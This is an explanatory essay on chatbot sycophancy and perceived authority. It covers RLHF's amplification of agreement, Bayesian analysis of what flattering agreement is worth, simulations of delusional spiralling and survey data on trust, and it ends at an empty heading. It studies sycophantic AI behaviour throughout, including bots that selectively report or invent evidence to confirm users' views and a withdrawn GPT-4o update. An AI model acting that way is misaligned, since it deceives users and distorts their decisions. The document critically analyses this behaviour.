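# Chatbots as Perceived Authorities and the Harm Done by Their Agreement

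## What does it mean for authority to multiply the harm of agreement?

People bring private troubles, as well as homework and code, to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the replies often take the user's side. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement goes beyond what the facts warrant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy is riskier because people wrongly regard machines as more objective, expert and authoritative than humans.

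A woman has quarrelled with her sister over who should look after their father, and she wants to know whether she was right to hang up on her. She asks a friend, a forum where strangers vote on such disputes, and a chatbot. All of them say she was right. The friend knows both sisters and likes one of them better. The strangers know neither sister, and a few of them are rude. The chatbot, like the strangers, has only her account to go on, but it gives an even, well-organised answer within seconds. If she decides not to apologise, the chatbot may have contributed more to that decision than the friend did, either because it agrees with nearly everyone or because she gives its agreement more weight.

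### Unwarranted agreement and perceived authority

Validation (also called "agreement" or "affirmation" here) is any reply that tells users their belief, action or self-image is right. Much of it is deserved. Sycophancy is undeserved validation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses what users assert, want or think of themselves when it should have corrected them, added a reservation or held its ground.

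An answer key settles what is appropriate for factual questions, but there is no key for the quarrel. The woman's view of it is a contested personal belief, meaning a belief about one's own life, relationships, worth or convictions on which informed people disagree or the model lacks the facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give separate labels to claims with serious evidence on both sides, claims that rest on values or faith, and personal experiences that no outsider can establish. The woman's story mixes these. Whether her sister had promised to come on Saturday is a fact the chatbot cannot check, whether hanging up was acceptable is a matter of values, and only she can report how hurt she felt. So "unwarranted" cannot simply mean "false" in such a case. A reply that flatly declares her right is unwarranted even if she was right, because the chatbot has only her side of the story.

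A chatbot can also validate a user while contradicting what they literally said. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for affirmation of the user's actions, perspective and self-image. In their example, someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the answer "You did what's right for you". *ELEPHANT* (2025) treats social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people derive from their self-image. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, measure it without reference to a correct answer, by asking readers of a conversation to rate the chatbot for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. These measures can give different counts for the same replies, so when two studies report different rates, the difference may come from how they measured sycophancy.

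Perceived epistemic authority is the extent to which a person believes a source knows better than they do about a subject, whether or not it does. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, contrasts this with de facto authority, which a source has only if it is in a substantially better position than the person. For example, Jäger notes that we would not normally count an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. Authority is also limited to a domain, so a virologist's authority on viruses does not extend to plumbing.

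Chatbots make that last condition harder to meet because the same chatbot answers questions about tax, viruses and family in the same tone. A user who has checked its answers on tax has some reason to trust it on tax, but that record is no evidence that it is right about a woman described to it only in her sister's complaint. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that patients who trust a clinician rely on training, experience and a body of knowledge. It suggests that a chatbot's humanlike language may encourage people to rely on the text itself instead of checking the facts.

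Perceived objectivity is how neutral a person takes a source to be, and it is the part of perceived authority that experiments measure most often. It is distinct from expertise. A defence lawyer knows the law but takes the client's side, while a passer-by who saw the accident may be neutral without knowing any law. In a family quarrel, neutrality probably matters more than expertise, since the woman is looking for someone without a stake in it.

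### Why training on human ratings produces agreement

Developers train a language model on a large body of text, then adjust it to give replies that people like. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare replies to the same prompt, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies that the preference model scores highly. If raters even slightly prefer replies that side with the user, the scores will reflect that preference. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found such a preference in one widely used set of comparisons, alongside a preference for truthful replies.

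Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the lean grows. Let *A* be 1 when a reply agrees with a mistaken user and 0 when it corrects them, let *r* be the reward the reply earns, and let *β* measure how hard training pushes towards reward. For small *β*,

change in the probability of agreement ≈ *β* × Cov(*A*, *r*),

where the covariance runs over the replies the model would have given before this stage. In words, agreement rises if agreeing replies earn more on average than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 30 replies out of 100, every agreeing reply earns one unit more than every correcting reply, and *β* is 1. The exact version of the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, about 2.7, and the model ends up agreeing in 54 replies out of 100.

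Raters may favour agreement because a supportive reply is pleasant to read, and because a rater who shares the user's mistake will take agreement for accuracy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's verdict on her own quarrel is in that position. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal from such buttons to an update of its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists that signal among several changes that together probably weakened the main check on sycophancy.

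Human ratings are only part of the cause, though. In three sets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user deserved agreement. They also traced inappropriate agreement to grading rubrics that a language model writes around values such as supportiveness, and to user profiles that a deployed chatbot receives with the question. Ratings still matter a good deal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe human feedback as central to current training and note that most of it records what people like in the short term.

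### Harm as a product

The worry about authority becomes easier to test once the harm is split into factors:

expected harm = number of requests × rate of unwarranted agreement × shift in belief per agreement × cost of acting on the belief

Training affects how often a chatbot agrees without warrant, while its perceived authority, if the worry is right, affects how far each agreement shifts a person's belief. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a quarrel and the chatbot agrees without warrant in 40 per cent of cases. Each such agreement moves the person 5 points on a 100-point scale of confidence, and each point does them harm equivalent to £2, through apologies and visits not made. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.4 × 5 × £2, or £4,000. Doubling either the shift to 10 points or the rate to 80 per cent makes it £8,000. The total alone doesn't show which of the two changed, and the remedies differ.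 A developer can train a model to agree less, whereas reducing a shift that comes from misplaced trust requires changing what users think the agreement is worth.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in a related field. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change (efficacy). It also separates belief change from harm, since a changed belief hurts someone only if it works against their interests. The formula accounts for this with its cost factor, which is small when, for example, a woman becomes surer that she was right but phones her sister anyway.

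The formula simplifies in at least two ways. First, multiplying averages is safe only if the factors vary independently, and they may not. If the people who defer most to chatbots also bring them the most serious decisions, the true harm exceeds the product of the averages. Second, harm need not rise smoothly with belief, because a small shift can be enough to stop someone from apologising. Also, not every shift is a mistake. How far her belief should move depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to agree if she was right than if she was wrong.

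### Three claims about chatbots

Complaints about chatbots as false authorities tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The simplest claim is that chatbots agree more often than people do. Researchers test it by giving both the same cases and counting how often each agrees. Cheng and colleagues, for example, took posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was at fault, and counted how often chatbots endorsed the poster's conduct when the vote had gone against the poster. A higher rate for chatbots supports the claim, and an equal or lower rate on comparable cases refutes it. Neither result shows whether chatbots have authority, because a chatbot could be more sycophantic than people without convincing anyone.

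The source version of the authority claim holds that identical agreement moves people more when they think it comes from a chatbot than when they think it comes from a person. A test has to keep the wording the same and change only the label, because otherwise a difference might come from length, polish or the quality of the arguments. A larger shift under the label "chatbot" would support the claim, while an equal shift, or a larger one under the label "person", would count against it. A non-significant difference refutes the claim only if the study was precise enough to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

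According to the perception version, the same agreement shifts people more when they think the adviser, human or machine, is more objective or expert. The claim is supported if the shift grows with perceived objectivity, and it fails if researchers raise perceived objectivity and the shift stays the same size.

Evidence for one version is not evidence for the other, because either can hold while the other fails. The perception version could hold without the source version if people on average find chatbots no more objective than a sensible stranger, or find them more objective but also colder, so that the two impressions cancel out. The reverse could happen if a chatbot's label adds force to its agreement for some reason unrelated to objectivity, such as novelty.

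### How experiments measure the shift

The most direct method is to ask people to rate a belief before and after showing them something. Akbulut and colleagues have participants rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, and compare the change with that of a control group who read information cards. Other experiments skip the first rating and assign people to conditions at random, which makes the groups alike on average before they read anything. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers keep the text the same and vary the source label, telling some participants that a person wrote it and others that an AI system did.

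Research on advice has a measure of its own. In the judge-advisor set-up, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) lays out, a participant makes a judgement, sees advice and then makes a final judgement. For numerical estimates, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) computes the weight of advice as the share of the distance to the advice that the revision covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

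Someone who guesses 200, hears 300 and settles on 240 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. This weight can't be calculated when an adviser simply agrees, because the denominator, the gap between the advice and the first estimate, is zero. Studies of disagreement can therefore show how much people heed machines in general, but the effect of agreement has to be measured another way, usually by having people rate how confident they are or how far they believe they are in the right.

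Studies use different scales, so researchers often restate a difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A difference that is larger in raw points can have a smaller *d*. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a difference of 6.77 points in persuasion has a *d* of 0.25, while a difference of 0.71 on a seven-point scale has a *d* of 0.49, because answers on the seven-point scale lie much closer together.

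Both versions of the authority claim are about an interaction, and it is easy to mistake a main effect for one. A main effect is the average difference that one variable makes across all levels of the other. In an interaction, the size of one variable's effect depends on the other variable, called the moderator. A "multiplier" of harm is a moderator. The invented figures below are mean answers, from 1 to 7, to the question "How much were you in the right?"

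| Source label | Reply disagrees | Reply agrees | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| A chatbot | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Agreement has a main effect of 1.5, the average of 1.0 and 2.0. The label has no main effect, since both rows average 4.0, but agreement has twice as large an effect when it comes from the chatbot. A researcher who looked only at the label's main effect would miss this and conclude that the source makes no difference. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of agreement, 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the source version predicts that it will be above zero. If the chatbot's row had been 4.0 and 5.0, the label would have had a main effect of 0.5 and there would have been no interaction. Hearing from a chatbot would then make people feel more in the right whether or not it agreed with them.

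In the table, the chatbot's disagreement also has a stronger effect, lowering the rating to 3.0. Authority of this kind would strengthen correction as much as flattery. The table cannot show how much of each gap comes from agreement raising people's confidence and how much from disagreement lowering it. An experiment would need a neutral condition to separate the two, such as the impartial chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Neutrality is hard to produce, though. Cheng and colleagues left it out of their experiments with people and report that readers often took "neutral" replies as tacit approval.

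For the perception version the moderator is a rating of the adviser's objectivity, and the analysis fits an equation:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × agreement + *b*₂ × objectivity + *b*₃ × (agreement × objectivity)

The effect of agreement for a given reader is then *b*₁ + *b*₃ × objectivity, so the perception version predicts a positive *b*₃. A positive *b*₃ is weaker evidence for that version if participants rate the adviser after reading its reply, because being persuaded by the reply may lead them to call the adviser objective. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to descriptions of the adviser as more or less objective.

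Detecting an interaction also takes many participants. In a two-by-two study with equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many participants. A study large enough to show that agreement sways people may be far too small to show whether a chatbot's agreement sways them more.

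## How much evidence is a chatbot's agreement?

A chatbot has told the woman that she was right to hang up on her sister. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence, such as this agreement, by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. A smoke alarm that sounds in 90 per cent of fires and on 1 per cent of evenings without a fire has a ratio of 90. An alarm that sounds every evening, whether or not there is a fire, has a ratio of 1, so the household learns nothing from it.

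### Does a model speak for accumulated human knowledge?

The ratio would be high if a model's answers reflected what people have collectively learned, and on many subjects there is a fair case that they do. Developers train models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, from textbooks and court rulings to decades of forum posts, and the answers contain much of what the writers knew. Models also do well where someone can check the answers. By late 2026 they were writing proofs of research-level mathematics that a computer could verify line by line.

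A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but the quarrel can't be checked from the text alone. The training text has no record of what the sister said on the phone, and the prompt gives only the user's version. Even a model that excels at mathematics can't predict her reply any better than a stranger could. At most, it can draw on its training text for what people generally think about hanging up on relatives, and training on human ratings tilts even that answer towards agreeing with the user.

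The training text is also full of repetition. If 400 blog posts repeat one columnist's claim about family estrangement, the claim may appear 401 times. Developers remove exact copies, but paraphrases can get through. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a search engine returns a list of documents and leaves the reader to judge them, whereas a chatbot merges its sources into one fluent answer. The reader can't easily tell whether that answer comes from forty independent observers or one.

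People can mistake repetition for independent agreement even when the repetition is in plain view. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic article, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same five, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Compared with this third group, readers who had four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident of improvement on a scale from 0 to 100, and readers whose four optimistic articles cited one expert were 13 points more confident. Participants in every group could pick out the experts they had read about at well above chance, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

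The pattern held when the articles were replaced with essays about a Swedish tax, written by students who plainly had no expertise of their own. It also held when participants had to recall the sources before giving their judgement. In a fourth experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable. Those participants showed no significant difference between separate and repeated sources either, but each group had only about forty people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

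The one clear exception was the question of whether a bear had appeared on a school campus. Reports from four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four reports from a single witness raised it by only 4. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can simply observe. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes a follow-up in which the illusion shrank once readers could see that the sources had used different data and methods.

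None of these experiments involved a chatbot, but they suggest how a user could go wrong with one. Whether the sister promised to come on Saturday is like the bear case, and most people would see that a chatbot that has heard about it from one person is not a second witness. Whether hanging up was acceptable is more like the tax case, where people may well count one source several times. If a user asks three chatbots about the quarrel and they agree, their answers are much weaker evidence than three independent opinions, because the models share some of their training text and were trained in similar ways.

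### Should anyone defer to a chatbot?

Some philosophers hold that a person should stop weighing evidence altogether when dealing with a real authority. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that an authority's view should preempt one's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than adding to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the idea to a thesis by the philosopher Joseph Raz and notes that it has drawn criticism.

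*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for preemption, which is based on track records. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions of some kind, a layperson is right on 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. If the layperson always follows the adviser, she is right 90 per cent of the time. If she overrules the adviser in half of their disagreements, without being able to tell when the adviser is wrong, she is right only 80 per cent of the time.

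The argument barely applies to the quarrel. It depends on the adviser having a track record on similar questions, and nobody has one for verdicts on family disputes. It also depends on the adviser being better placed to judge than the person asking, but the chatbot, unlike the woman, was not on the phone call.

Zagzebski was writing about human authorities, but in "Artificial epistemic authorities" (2025), Rico Hauswald asks whether a machine could be one. Mizrahi explains an obvious obstacle in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025). On the standard view, an authority knows or understands more than a novice, and a language model knows nothing if it has no beliefs. Yet people's dealings with models look much like their dealings with experts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises the resemblance as unequal knowledge, opacity and deference. Hauswald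 responds by revising the concept of authority. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its output as a sign of the truth strong enough to justify adopting the belief it suggests, and this is warranted only if the output is reliably related to the truth.

Others disagree. Mizrahi argues that a model does not deserve such respect because it produces text without regard for truth and cannot answer for what it produces. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar objection by arguing that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would leave these concepts as they are and reason about a model as if it were a human witness.

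Hauswald's condition requires that an output vary with the truth, which makes it useful whether or not machines have minds. A thermometer has no beliefs, but its reading is still good evidence of the temperature. Sycophantic agreement varies with the user's opinion rather than the truth, so it would fail the condition even if the model were conscious and brilliant.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reject the comparison with a thermometer. They describe seven "fault lines" between human and machine judgement, from perception to values, and argue that a language model has no internal process for forming, testing or revising a belief. They use the term Epistemia for the resulting condition, in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and the user has the feeling of knowing without having done the work. In their view, this problem would remain even if the answers were accurate. They do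 not consider it misplaced authority, because that would presuppose a source capable of deserving trust.

The claim that models do no genuine reasoning is now hard to reconcile with their long proofs that pass a mechanical check. And if the argument holds even when a chatbot is accurate, it concerns what people lose by not thinking a question through, rather than whether the answer is good evidence. Their point about withholding judgement applies better to the sisters' quarrel. A sensible person who has heard from only one sister may decline to say who was right, whereas a chatbot tends to give a verdict when asked.

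Lange himself thinks a user should treat an AI system's output as one reason among others. Even when a system has earned authority, he thinks the user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the domain in which others have validated the system, if there are signs of systematic bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has reasons the system probably did not consider. At least three of these conditions apply to the woman: nobody has validated chatbots on family quarrels, they tend to agree with users, and she remembers things about her sister that she left out of the prompt. Lange also says that AI systems are free of social and economic pressures, which may reduce conflicts of interest. This is plausible for software that reads X-rays, but training a chatbot on users' approval gives it something very like a conflict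 of interest.

### What agreement is worth when the chatbot would agree anyway

The cost of that lean can be put in numbers. Suppose that with probability *p* the chatbot agrees regardless of the merits. The rest of the time it judges the case, agreeing with true beliefs at rate *a* and with false ones at rate *b*. Then

likelihood ratio of agreement = [*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

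Let *a* be 0.9 and *b* be 0.1, so the chatbot judges well when it isn't flattering. If it never flatters, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If it flatters half the time, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7.

Suppose the woman began with a 30 per cent belief that she was right, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1.7 raises them to 0.73, a belief of about 42 per cent. If she takes the chatbot for an impartial judge, she multiplies by 9 instead and arrives at about 79 per cent.

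Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 people in her position, 300 were right and 700 were wrong. The chatbot agrees with 285 of the 300 and 385 of the 700. So it tells 670 people that they were right, and 285 of them, or 43 per cent, were.

| Chance that the chatbot agrees regardless (*p*) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 79% |
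| 0.25 | 2.8 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 30% |

Most of the loss occurs at low rates of flattery. A chatbot that flatters one time in four loses more than two-thirds of its ratio, because it agrees much more often with false beliefs that it would otherwise reject nine times in ten.

Measurements suggest that 0.5 is a plausible figure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two studies. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases across medical and mathematical questions. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average in response to a simple statement of opinion. If *b* is 0.1, Wang's average corresponds to a *p* of about 0.6. But these are 2025 results on questions with known answers, and newer models may do better or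 worse on quarrels.

Hearing only one side weakens a chatbot's agreement as evidence even further, even if the chatbot never flatters anyone. A person in the wrong usually tells a story in which she sounds right. Suppose an honest judge who hears only such stories agrees with 60 per cent of the people who were wrong. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the woman should move from 30 to 39 per cent. If the chatbot also flatters half the time, she should move only to 34 per cent. A friend's agreement is also weaker evidence if the friend has heard only her side.

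Flattery does not weaken disagreement as evidence, however, because the chatbot disagrees only when it is judging the case. With the original figures, a chatbot that flatters half the time disagrees with 5 per cent of the people who were right and 45 per cent of those who were wrong. Disagreement is therefore nine times as likely if she was wrong, as it would be from an adviser that never flattered, and it should lower her confidence that she was right from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

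Perceived authority can enter the calculation as an exponent, *k*, on the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)ᵏ

Someone with a *k* of 1 gives agreement its proper weight, and someone with a *k* of 0 ignores it. The woman needs a *k* of about 4 to reach 79 per cent on agreement that is really worth 1.7, which means she treats it as though four separate advisers of the same quality had all agreed with her. If the source version of the authority claim is true, the label "chatbot" raises *k*; if the perception version is true, perceived objectivity or expertise raises it. Someone who has learned to regard chatbots as flatterers might have a *k* below 1.

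Under preemption, she would discard her own estimate of 30 per cent and adopt the view of an adviser she thought was right nine times in ten. This would raise her confidence even further, to about 90 per cent.

The exponent has a flaw. If the chatbot always agrees, its ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the formula predicts that even a devoted user's confidence would not change. But a user who mistook such a chatbot for an impartial judge would become 79 per cent confident. Her error is about how the chatbot works, so a fuller model has to include her beliefs about that.

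### Repeated agreement and delusional spirals

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and ran it over long conversations. They wanted to explain documented cases of chatbot users becoming certain of outlandish beliefs, and to find out whether this could happen to someone who reasons flawlessly.

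The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out only 50 per cent confident in it. She begins each round by voicing an opinion, with a probability equal to her current confidence, so at 70 per cent she says "safe" seven times in ten. The bot then privately draws two pieces of news, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise pointing away from it. It reports one of them, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

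The bot's report depends on π, the share of its replies that are sycophantic. In an impartial reply, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and makes one up if neither piece will do. It has no fixed belief to promote, so if she changes her mind in the next round, it supports the new opinion.

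In this model, a naive user treats every reply as impartial. Each report for a belief multiplies her odds on it by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5), and each report against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50 per cent, twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth will raise her confidence in the falsehood to over 99 per cent. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99 per cent within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

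Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. They were significantly more common even at a π of 0.1, and the rate rose to one half at a π of 1, where the bot's reports don't depend on the truth and her early opinions determine which way she goes. A comparison bot that made up results at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every π above zero, because its errors did not reinforce hers.

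Chandra and colleagues then stopped the bot from lying, so a sycophant could only choose which of the two real pieces of evidence to report. Spirals became less common but still rose with π, and the increase was again significant from 0.1. They still rose because the sycophant can select evidence that favours the false belief. When the user voices that belief, an impartial bot reports something in its favour 40 per cent of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces favours it, which happens 64 per cent of the time, so most of the accurate reports she hears from it support the false belief.

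Their other remedy was to tell the user that the bot may be sycophantic and how it chooses a sycophantic reply, but not how often it gives one (π). The informed user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates π and the truth together. Spirals became much less common at every level of π, though the rate stayed significantly above the impartial baseline for values from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate fell from about 0.6 upwards because sycophancy that frequent is easier to detect. A truthful sycophant misled the informed user more effectively than one that made facts up. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy being harder to detect when the bot selects facts than when it fabricates them.

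The naive user assumes the chatbot is completely impartial, while the informed user trusts its impartiality only as far as its behaviour justifies. They hear from the same bot and reason equally well, so the gap between their spiral rates measures how much misplaced authority adds to the risk in this model. It accounts for a large part of the risk, but some remains without it, because an informed user can still mistake a run of replies for honest evidence.

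Real warnings will probably close less of the gap, because the informed user knows exactly how flattery works and always applies that knowledge, while someone who reads a warning label learns only that a chatbot may be too agreeable.

### More confidence without more knowledge

Batista and Griffiths proved a related result. Their user also voices a hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it. The bot replies with the kind of evidence she would expect if that hypothesis were true, and she treats it as evidence from the world. Her belief in each hypothesis after the exchange, averaged over the hypotheses she might voice and the evidence she might receive, equals her belief before it.

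Suppose 100 people each think it 30 per cent likely that they were right in a quarrel. Thirty tell the bot that they were right, and 70 tell it that they were wrong. The bot gives evidence for the view a person has voiced nine times in ten. Then 27 of the 30 and 7 of the 70 get evidence that they were right, and the confidence of these 34 people rises to 79 per cent. For the other 66, it falls to about 5 per cent. The average is still 30 per cent. Nobody has learned anything, because the bot's evidence didn't depend on the facts of the quarrel, but everyone has become more certain one way or the other. As the exchanges continue, each person's belief tends to concentrate on a single hypothesis.

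The average stays the same only if people voice each view as often as they believe it. That seems doubtful for quarrels, because people who privately suspect they were wrong may still start with the version that flatters them. If all 100 told the bot they had been right, the average would rise from 30 to 72 per cent after one exchange.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but many other rules fit, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model's instructions varied between five groups of participants.

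| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default model, no instructions about which sequences to give | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sequences that fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Enthusiastic praise, no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | not reported |
| Sequences that break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

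People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because most of them had the wrong rule. With the default model, nearly everyone was wrong, yet the average participant became slightly more confident. Deliberately contradicting people helped less than showing them random numbers. Unlike a sycophantic source's responses, the random sequences were independent of the participant's guess and came from the whole range of even numbers.

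Some other comparisons are less secure. The default model and the deliberately confirming one did not differ significantly, and Batista and Griffiths count them as equivalent, but their equivalence margin allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default model's rate. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1 per cent of the random group giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8 per cent of the confirming group, and the people who left may have been the most baffled. This is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if a fifth of the random group had left without a final answer and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 24 per cent, four times the default model's.

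### What the two models leave out

Both models assume that the naive user has complete faith in the bot and that her counterpart has complete faith in the proof. Neither paper measures how much authority people really grant a chatbot. The 2-4-6 experiment has no group who believed that a person was sending the sequences, so it can't show whether the same evidence would have misled participants less if they had thought it came from a person.

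The simulated users also have no one else to talk to. The woman has friends and a father, and her sister may call back. Any of them could give her evidence that doesn't depend on what she told the chatbot, which is the most valuable kind in both models.

In both models the chatbot supplies evidence, either a news item or a sequence of numbers, but much social sycophancy contains none. "You did what's right for you" gives the woman no new fact, so it can affect her belief only if she treats the verdict itself as evidence. Perceived authority may matter most in such cases. There may also be no hidden truth for her to find, and 99 per cent confidence that hanging up was acceptable is not a delusion as Chandra and colleagues define it.

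Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their task is abstract and has low stakes. They note that convictions about politics or social life may be harder to shift than a guess about numbers, or that the effect may be stronger on those topics because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence.

The same mathematics applies to people. Chandra and colleagues compare the sycophantic bot to subordinates who agree with everything their superiors say, and to adolescent friends who confirm each other's worries until both are more anxious. A friend who flattered the woman as often as the bot did, and whom she trusted as much, would mislead her just as badly.

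## Do people treat machines as authorities?

The naive user in the simulations believed every reply was an impartial report. Few people say they do this. In polls, users rate chatbots as far less accurate than doctors and about as accurate as fellow patients. But in experiments, many people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, and access to the chatbot makes them more confident.

### What people tell pollsters

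In October 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,111 US adults about health. Half the sample rated the accuracy of "the health information you get" from each source they used, even rarely, on a five-point scale from "extremely accurate" to "not at all accurate" (*Health and Wellness Survey*, 2026). They rated convenience on a similar scale.

| Source | Extremely or very accurate | Somewhat accurate | Not too or not at all accurate | Extremely or very convenient |
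|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65% | 30% | 4% | 49% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 42% | 9% | 59% |
| People with a similar health issue | 22% | 64% | 13% | 28% |
| AI chatbots | 18% | 58% | 23% | 48% |
| Social media | 7% | 44% | 47% | 40% |

The gap between chatbots and fellow patients is too small to support a strong conclusion, but the gap between chatbots and doctors is very large. Confidence in chatbots is probably lower still among the general public, because the 59 per cent who never get health information from a chatbot did not rate one. Chatbots match doctors on convenience, so people may use them heavily without regarding them as authorities.

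The same survey asked Americans what matters to them in those who give them health information. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75 per cent considered medical training extremely or very important and 73 per cent said the same of openness about conflicts of interest, but only 23 per cent said so of being likable.

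Few Americans turn to a chatbot first for health guidance. In a YouGov survey, 24 per cent said they first turn to a search engine, 22 per cent to a healthcare professional, 12 per cent to friends or family, 8 per cent to AI tools and 2 per cent to online forums.

In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever use one "for emotional support or advice", which is closer to a family quarrel than health questions are. A fifth of them did, or a tenth of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among people who don't use chatbots, 45 per cent gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. By June, more Americans thought that chatbots hurt people who use them for support than thought they help. The split was 39 to 19 per cent for loneliness, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental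 health support* (2026). It was narrower for stress, at 29 to 22 per cent, and Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) adds that about three in ten were unsure.

None of these polls had people compare a chatbot's verdict on a family dispute with a friend's. They also measure opinions of chatbots in general, and a person can be cautious about chatbots in general while accepting each reply. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that nearly all of those who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful, which is much more favorable than the accuracy ratings from the previous autumn.

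### The machine heuristic

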